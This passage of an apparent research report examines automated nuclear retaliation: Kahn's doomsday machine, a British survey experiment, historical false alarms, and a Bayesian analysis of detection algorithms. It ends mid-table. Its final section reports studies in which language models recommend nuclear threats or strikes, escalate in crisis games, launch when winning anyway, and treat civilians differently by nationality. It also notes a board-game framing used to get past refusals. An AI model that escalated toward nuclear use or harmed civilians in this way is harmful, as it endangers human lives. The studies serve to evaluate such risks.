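Kahn (2014) imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, an extract from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. His device would cost perhaps $10 billion and be buried thousands of feet underground, with a computer connecting it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would destroy all human life.

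He described two variants. The "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would monitor world affairs and enforce a published list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. The "Homicide Pact Machine" would respond to a direct attack by ensuring that the two countries destroyed each other, but would not kill everyone else.

Kahn rejected the doomsday machine, although it seemed an ideal deterrent to a direct attack apart from possible coding errors. A planner must also ask what happens if deterrence fails, and a failure would kill too many people and leave nobody able to intervene. Removing the computer would not solve the problem, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the world. Building such a machine might also provoke an opponent more than an attack would. Kahn thought most leaders would sooner accept something close to surrender, or a large risk of surprise attack,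 than buy one. He had worried that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for the device, but found that almost everyone rejected the idea.

According to Wohlstetter, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. A deterrent that is both inexorable and controllable is hard to build, because any means of stopping a mistaken launch gives an adversary reason to hope that the owner will also stop short of retaliating against a real attack.

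Lowther and McGiffin's design is far less extreme than Kahn's, since the president could choose limited responses and return the system to manual control. But an adversary that knew this could try to frighten the president into turning the system off. The threat would be most believable during the few minutes of an attack, when nobody had time to do that, and less believable during the days of crisis beforehand.

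### An experiment on British MPs and the public

American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether people find automated threats more believable. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published the results in the journal *International Organization* as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version, gives more detail about the members of parliament (MPs).

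The scenario is set in 2030. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

Respondents read one or both versions of the threat. In the non-automated version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated one, the system was on.

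- **Study 1 (September 2023)** surveyed 800 members of the public. About half read each version.
- **Study 2 (February 2024)** surveyed about 1,060 members of the public. It left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the contrast weaker.
- **Study 3 (October 2024)** surveyed 117 MPs, who read both versions in random order, with the wording of Study 2. About 67 per cent were Labour, compared with 61 per cent of all MPs.

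Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and the chance that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO stayed behind it. They also rated their support, on a seven-point scale, for Britain joining NATO in crossing the line. The table shows how answers differed between the automated and non-automated threats.

| | Study 1: public | Study 2: public | Study 3: MPs |
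|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of launch if NATO crosses the line** | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Lower (p < 0.05) | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
| **Chance of a mistaken launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if automation had no effect. Schwartz and Horowitz give no confidence intervals for these results, but they can be roughly estimated from the p-values. For the 12.3-point rise in Study 1, the 95 per cent interval runs at most from about 5 to 20 points. For the 9-point fall among MPs, it runs from about 1 to 17 points.

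In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly change how threatening the public found Russia, or its support for military spending or nuclear disarmament.

### Why the MPs' answers differed

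The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but hardly more likely to believe it. On average they put the chance of a Russian launch at 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought it easier to explain backing down to voters if the threat was unprecedented.

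The result could also be due to chance. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale the shift was only 0.18 points, and *Out of the Loop* reports a p-value of about 0.04, which appears to come from a test only for a change in the predicted direction. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.08, which most researchers would not count as significant.

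Making the nuclear threat explicit affected the MPs more than automating it did. The MPs also read an ambiguous warning, in which Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, the explicit, non-automated threat raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and the automated threat raised it by 0.56. A leader could therefore get about 70 per cent of the automated threat's effect by making an explicit threat and keeping control of the weapons.

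The public's fear of accidents further complicates the result. A threat deters by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it did not, so the extra danger of crossing the line barely changed. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could persuade a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down gets the system turned off, but a target that expects the danger to continue has less reason to back down. The MPs saw little difference in accident risk, perhaps because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly.

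### What a hypothetical threat can show

The survey is good evidence that automation can change how people react to a threat when the rest of the scenario stays roughly the same. It cannot show how a cabinet would behave in a real crisis, with allies to consult, intelligence to question and more than one military option. Most MPs would not make the decision, and few are nuclear experts. The survey also covered only one country's responses to one adversary. British respondents had seen Russia make nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out, which may have made them sceptical, but they also knew that Russia had accepted enormous losses there.

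The experiment tested a threat to use nuclear weapons in response to conventional military action, not an American dead hand. Such a threat is much harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. The result does not carry over directly to nuclear attacks, because an attacker may already expect a human leader to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz leave it to later research whether automation would help deter a nuclear first strike, particularly for countries that lack a secure ability to retaliate.

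### Automation in the hands of an aggressor

Perimeter was a defensive system, meant to answer an American first strike. In the Estonian scenario, Russia invades first and then uses an automatic threat to keep NATO from responding. Schelling's logic works equally well here, because an invader that has already taken the territory can turn on its system and leave NATO with the last clear chance to avoid nuclear war.

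Pakistan tried something similar without automation in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation. India fought back, and sceptics of nuclear coercion cite the war as an example of its failure. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automation could make such threats more believable, and that a government losing a war might be desperate enough to try it. They call the effects in their surveys "meaningful but modest", since many respondents did not change their minds.

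An aggressor that made such a threat would face some political backlash. In Study 1, the public saw Russia as more dangerous and supported higher military spending after explicit nuclear threats than after the ambiguous warning. But automating the threat did not significantly increase either effect, and new weapons would take years to arrive, while the threat would either work immediately or fail.

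A computer also needs a rule, which an opponent can try to get around. A system that responds to missiles and strike aircraft might not respond to ground troops or a naval blockade. In Study 1, however, explicit threats reduced support even for military action that Putin had not forbidden. Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to use war games to prepare for automated threats, and suggest that governments announce in advance that they will sanction any country found to be building such a system.

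### Proving that the system is on

In the survey's scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real adversary would have to find this out for itself, and the owner would struggle to prove it. Publishing the source code could reveal a weakness, and outsiders still could not tell whether the system was running it. A demonstration, such as the Soviet Union's 1984 test of Perimeter, would show that the system could launch a missile, but not that it would be on during a crisis or that nobody could override it.

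Governments also have a reason to bluff, because a false claim could bring the same advantage without the risk of an accidental war. Suppose one government in twenty would really turn on such a system in a crisis, and half of the others would falsely claim to have done so. Out of 1,000 governments, 50 would make the claim truthfully and 475 falsely, so a claim would have a 9.5 per cent chance of being true, barely above the 9 per cent threshold in the game. If all the others bluffed, the chance would fall to 5 per cent, and the claim alone would no longer deter.

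Schwartz and Horowitz write that a state's claim to have automated nuclear launch would be more believable given high stakes, an autocrat who distrusts the armed forces, a record of truthful threats, or intelligence from spies or intercepted messages. Rapid progress in AI also makes it easier to believe that a country could build such a system. It is harder to believe that a leader would give up the power to stop it, and an adversary could never rule out a hidden off switch. Governments that promise to keep a human in control cannot easily prove that either.

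### When both sides commit first

Committing to an automatic response works best when only one side does it. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do so at once, they crash. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to answer an American doomsday machine by rushing to build its own. Each side would then race to be the first to publish a list of the acts that would trigger its machine. The lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side's machine.

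Suppose two governments are disputing a territory. If only one turns on an automatic threat, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If neither does, both get 0. If both do and their rules conflict, each loses 100. A government that sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival has already committed itself expects 4.5 from turning its system on and −0.5 from waiting, so it turns the system on. If the rival reasons the same way before learning of this, both threats are in force and each side has already broken the other's rules.

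Two systems that responded only to nuclear attack would not conflict in this way, because both could stay on indefinitely as long as neither side fired. But if one launched on a false alarm, the other would then be responding to a real attack.

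## How often would an automatic system mistake a false alarm for an attack?

Missile-warning systems produce many alarms, and officers dismiss almost all of them quickly. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, records 3,703 routine conferences of American warning officers in 18 months. The officers held another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. None led to the final stage, a conference with the president.

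Two of those four alarms had outside causes. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and in March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch appeared to threaten an unusual area. The other two came from faults in American computers.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The alarm lasted about eight minutes. Radar sites detected no attack, and officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Satellite data showed no missiles either.

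NORAD, the American-Canadian warning command, was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow entered the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

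A famous story about the November 1979 false alarm may belong to the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that a military aide, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 seems to fit the June error better, because that error filled screens with twos.

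On that June night, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Another display later showed 220 missiles as already landed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter.

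A faulty chip caused the false alarm by corrupting a test message. To check its communication lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles because it received its data by another route. Hart and Goldwater found that crews recognised the error within minutes because no satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers.

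Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, which popular accounts blame for the false alarms. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) points out that stray twos from the chip in the missile counts do not explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed 6 missiles on 6 June.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer that processed satellite data reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellite's visual picture showed no launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable.

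*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite, the sun and an American missile base in Montana were lined up, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor.

Podvig finds no evidence that anyone above Petrov was preparing to act on the alarm. Three higher command centres would have assessed it, and at most the leadership would have sent the preliminary command, which was not a launch order. Many accounts nevertheless credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and Chatham House, a London think tank, writes that the alarm could very easily have led to retaliation, given the political tension and the high alert of both arsenals. Podvig's account is more convincing because it is based on Soviet procedure, though Petrov could not have known how his superiors would respond.

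On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site, and its path resembled that of an American Trident missile. Such a missile could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack by exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crew. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not an attack, because it was flying away from Russia.

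President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". In the same article, Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him the next day. Ten years after the incident, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Russia had not officially disclosed the details.

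### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The table applies two possible automatic launch rules to these alarms. The first would launch as soon as a computer reported an attack. The second would read the sensors directly and launch only if both satellites and radars detected missiles.

| Alarm | One computer report is enough | Satellites and radars must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **1979, simulated attack** | Launch | No launch |
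| **June 1980, faulty chip** | Launch, if the system read the same data as Strategic Air Command | No launch |
| **1983, sunlight on clouds** | Launch | No launch |
| **1995, Norwegian rocket** | Launch, if one missile was enough | Possible launch, if a satellite also saw the rocket |

The second rule does much better because satellites detect heat and radars detect echoes, so the two are unlikely to make unrelated errors at the same moment. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared sensor but not a radar. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, but the moon would not have looked like a missile to an infrared sensor.

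Barrett's RAND study *False Alarms, True Dangers?* explains that this protection does not stop errors that arise after the data leave the sensors, as in 1980. It also fails when a real rocket registers on both sensors. A long-range missile with a conventional warhead would do so, and neither sensor could identify the warhead.

Waiting for radar would have prevented three of the four launches in the table, but it also takes time, so a designer who wanted automatic launch for its speed would have a reason to leave out that check. In a 1979 memo, published by the National Security Archive in 2019, Odom concluded that American warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify launching missiles on electronic warning.

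A system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, would not be triggered by a false report of missiles in flight, but it could mistake another kind of explosion for a nuclear one. Barrett cites estimates that about eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the force of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. In October 1990 American satellites detected one over the Pacific that looked like a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was. Perimeter would also have to lose contact with the leadership before it acted, so an asteroid alone should not trigger it.

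### How much does agreement prove?

In the dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin propose, a warning moves forward only if several algorithms of different designs agree. Bayes' rule can test how much this helps. It gives the probability that an alarm is real:

probability that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

Here "real alarms" means the yearly chance of an attack that the system detects, and "false alarms" means the yearly chance of an alarm without an attack. Nobody knows the true figures, so all three inputs below are assumptions:

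- The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year.
- The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks.
- Each of three algorithms has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year.

If the algorithms' errors are independent, the chance that all three give a false alarm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of a detected attack is 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099. The probability that an agreed alarm is real is therefore:

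0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

Even with three independent algorithms, half of all agreed alarms would be false, because real attacks are so rare.

Suppose instead that some of the errors share a cause. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. If 5 per cent of each algorithm's false alarms come from one shared cause, the probability that it makes all three fail in a given year is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. The probability that their remaining errors coincide is 0.095 × 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.09 per cent. The total probability of a false agreed alarm is therefore about 0.59 per cent a year, or once in 170 years, and the probability that an agreed alarm is real falls to about 14 per cent.

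Adding algorithms does little to solve this.

| Algorithms that must agree | Alarm is real, if errors are independent | Alarm is real, if 5% of errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 17% |

If five algorithms make errors independently, their agreement is almost conclusive evidence of an attack. But if there is even a small chance that a single cause makes them all fail together, adding more algorithms cannot raise the probability that the attack is real above 17 per cent. In the "Swiss cheese" model that Lowther and McGiffin rely on, such a common-cause failure is a hole that runs through every slice.

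The example underrates the benefit of independent algorithms because it treats them as agreeing if their false alarms occur in the same year. Real agreement would require the alarms to occur within the same few minutes. Independent errors would almost never coincide that closely, but shared errors would, so with three algorithms the 14 per cent would rise only to about 17.

The true share of false alarms with a common cause could be much higher than 5 per cent. Two of the four American alarms that led to a threat assessment conference in 1979 and 1980 began inside the computers and communication links. Any algorithm that took its data from those links, however well designed, would have received the same false data showing an attack. If half of all false alarms had a common cause, an agreed alarm would be real only about 2 per cent of the time. Four alarms are too few to establish a rate,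 and engineers have since corrected those faults. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes a separate site that NORAD built to stop test data from entering the live system again.

Requiring several algorithms to agree can prevent many errors, but it does not reliably prevent the fatal ones. Whether the algorithms use different sensors, links and training data matters more than how they are designed. The Soviet Union apparently improved its system in this way after 1983. According to Forden and colleagues, it began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not blind the system from both angles at once.

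### No real attacks to learn from

Developers could train an algorithm on thousands of recorded launches, but none of those were nuclear attacks. They would have to simulate attacks, which means deciding what an attack looks like. They might assume hundreds of missiles launched together, as Petrov did. An algorithm trained on such simulations might miss a small attack aimed at the leadership, or mistake an unusual exercise for an attack because it resembled the simulations. Three algorithms of different designs would share these weaknesses if they were trained on the same simulations. The 1979 false alarm also came from simulated data, which programmers had made to look like a Soviet attack. An algorithm trained to recognise simulated attacks would probably have classified that data as a real one.

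Testing cannot easily establish how often a system would raise a false agreed alarm. If a system runs for *n* years without one, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Thirty years without an error would show that the rate was below about 10 per cent a year, and showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years. Engineers can replay old sensor data much faster than real time, but the data include only faults and natural events that have already happened.

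### Provocation by a third party

The Bayes example treats errors as accidents, but someone might also cause one deliberately. Strategists use the term "catalytic nuclear war" for a war between two nuclear powers that a third country or group provokes. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that cyberattacks and AI-made disinformation are making such a war more plausible. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a false news report of an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons.

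That incident involved a public statement and no weapons, so it is weak evidence that deception could start a war. Barrett cites earlier research that found terrorists were much less likely than other causes to set off a false alarm. But deception weakens the case for relying on agreement among algorithms, because a deceiver would look for a deception that works on all of them. An automatic launch system would also make a successful deception more valuable, since nobody would have time to question the result.

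### People make mistakes too

Human crews have a mixed record. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 people correctly assessed the false data and prevented any irreversible step. Podvig is more critical. Officers could see that no sensor had detected an attack, yet they followed their checklists and called a threat assessment conference. An airborne command post took off over the Pacific, although every command post already believed the data were false. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error recurred. Strategic Air Command again ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the officers' conference ended.

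Soviet forces had similar lapses. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site simulated a Chinese attack to impress a visiting Communist Party official and did not warn his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent a combat alert order to about 30 missile command centres. According to Podvig, all but one recognised the mistake. If identical software had been making the decision at every centre, all of them would probably have obeyed the order.

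Calm conditions helped people make good decisions. According to Gates, before Brzezinski heard that the warning was false, he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same American alarms could have gone much worse if they had happened during a crisis or coincided with Soviet missile tests. Petrov doubted his warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and that reasoning would have failed against a real attack that began with a few.

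Better software could prevent some of these errors. In June 1980 a program that compared the screens with the sensors could have reported within seconds that no satellite or radar had detected the hundreds of missiles that had supposedly landed. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles and look for readings that indicate a broken sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

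These improvements would help a human crew as much as an automatic launcher. People also made many of their past mistakes when they could still correct them, for example by shutting down a bomber's engines, whereas nobody can recall a missile after launch.

### False launch or failed retaliation

A warning system can launch when there is no attack or fail to respond when there is one. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose each of three algorithms independently detects 99 per cent of attacks and again has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. The table compares requiring all three to agree with requiring at least two to agree.

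| Rule | Real attacks missed | Yearly chance of a false agreed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 3 in 100 | 0.1% |
| Any two agree | 3 in 10,000 | 2.8% |

False alarms can also lead to missed attacks. In 1980 Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning. Soviet operators' distrust of their warning systems protected them from false alarms but might have slowed their response to a real attack.

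How sure a system should be before it launches depends on how harmful each error would be:

minimum confidence = harm of a false launch ÷ (harm of a false launch + harm of failing to launch)

If launching on a false alarm and failing to launch during a real attack are equally harmful, the system should launch when an attack is more likely than not. If a false launch is 19 times as harmful, the system should launch only when the probability of an attack is at least 95 per cent. Launching at the 14 per cent probability in the example would make sense only if failing to launch were about six times as harmful as starting a nuclear war by mistake. The United States would find it hard to defend that judgement, since its submarines could still retaliate later if someone survived to give the order. A country that expected to lose all its weapons would have more to fear from waiting.

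Supporters could reply that an automatic system's main benefit is deterring attacks, not responding to them. But if the example's system ran all year, it would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of launching by mistake, six times the assumed chance of a real attack. Even if it deterred every attack, it would cause more nuclear wars than it prevented.

Lowther and McGiffin would let the president turn on automatic mode only in a crisis. If crises last two weeks a year and the whole risk of attack falls within them, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch would drop to about 0.02 per cent, and an agreed alarm would be real a little over 80 per cent of the time. The system would then prevent more wars than it caused if it deterred at least a quarter of attacks.

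That result depends on false alarms being no more common in a crisis than at other times. If they were ten times as common, an agreed alarm would be real only about 30 per cent of the time, and the system would cause at least twice as many wars as it prevented. Barrett explains that one reason to expect an increase is that leaders in a crisis may have to decide before officers can resolve ambiguous signals that the officers would normally dismiss. There is little evidence on the actual rate, but the American warning system produced false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

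## How do AI models, and people advised by machines, behave in nuclear crises?

Besides recognising an attack, someone making a nuclear decision has to judge what the other side intends and choose a response. Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models handle these two tasks in simulated crises. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to produce written answers. The researchers are concerned with decision support, such as summarising intelligence or suggesting options, and do not propose that chatbots should order launches.

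### A benchmark of 151 scenarios

Scale AI and CSIS built a test that the company presented on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing NDM Bench* (Scale AI, 2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or war. In these, a model advised a real nuclear-armed country and picked one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

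The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models.

The models' advice depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real governments have different nuclear policies. In a small sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

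The models' advice also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and two officers ask it the same question, there is a 32 per cent chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that only one of them receives that advice. An officer who asks once would not know that the answer was unstable. Stable answers are not necessarily safer, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

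An informal test of newer models found a sharper difference between countries. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians the strike would kill were Chinese, and in none when they were American. A related model, Opus 5.5, did not show this pattern. The test appeared on a personal blog and did not involve a nuclear strike, but a gap of 27 to 0 is too large to be due to chance.

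### A launch with no possible retaliation

Models are far more willing to launch when a game rewards it. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, two imaginary countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The model advises that country in the last of ten rounds. Launching destroys the rival, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game. The prompt says that the country's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

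In one version, the country was certain to win without launching. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three other models launched anyway in all 30 runs in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, Sonnet stopped launching altogether. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent in Japanese, where it often brought up the moral consequences of a strike. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run in either language. A safety test in one language may therefore be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in another. The game does not test deterrence, because the victim cannot strike back.

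### Payne's crisis games

In the most widely reported experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

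Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced their intended action. They then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both players' actions took effect at the same time, and the side that had escalated further gained territory. A player could win by building a large enough lead in territory. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

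The table shows how far each model escalated. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, and the percentages are shares of those 14. The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reached tactical nuclear use or higher** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Reached a threat against cities or higher** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
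| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% (once) | 14% (twice, by accident) |
| **Wins without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all but one of the games, or 95 per cent. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The 95 per cent figure slightly exaggerates actual use, because Payne counts every action at or above that level and two of the higher ones are only threats. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or a higher action in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

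Using nuclear weapons rarely made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 18 per cent of such moves according to Payne's main text, or 14 per cent (4 of 28) according to an appendix. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

### What the deadlines changed

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. In a typical game without a deadline, it went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with one it went as far as threatening to destroy the enemy's cities. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint were unprepared when it escalated. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training, which rewards answers that people find helpful and harmless, made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. He accepts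 that outsiders cannot prove this.

The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the enemy planned to overthrow the player's government. In another, players were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the stakes. The deadline also did not give the models less time to think, since they went through the same steps in the last turn as in the first. The result shows how GPT-5.2 responded to certain defeat, not how a person responds to having only a few minutes.

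### Accidents and scoring

Payne added random accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The LessWrong critique counts 46 accidents and notes that they caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

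This is a fair objection to describing GPT-5.2 as willing to start an all-out nuclear war. It does less to explain the tactical strikes, since the models also chose those on purpose and gave their reasons. The scoring is a larger problem, because a player that escalated less than its opponent lost territory, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. Those rules make the absence of concessions less surprising, although a careful leader might still have made one to avoid a nuclear war.

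### The experiments of 2024

The earliest of these studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used weaker models. It found that all five escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. Some runs turned into arms races, and a few ended in nuclear use. In each simulation, a model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

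*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is the most useful early study because it included people. It compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

Newer models plan further ahead than older ones. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further once the crisis became nuclear. Rivera and colleagues, who tested older models, had found only sudden escalations with no reliable pattern. Newer models are still unpredictable, as the low agreement between runs in NDM Bench shows. The experiments used different rules, so they cannot show whether newer models are more or less warlike than older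 ones. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so the comparison between people and recent models remains largely untested.

### What a simulated crisis can show

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country in a single decision | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
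| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached tactical use or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
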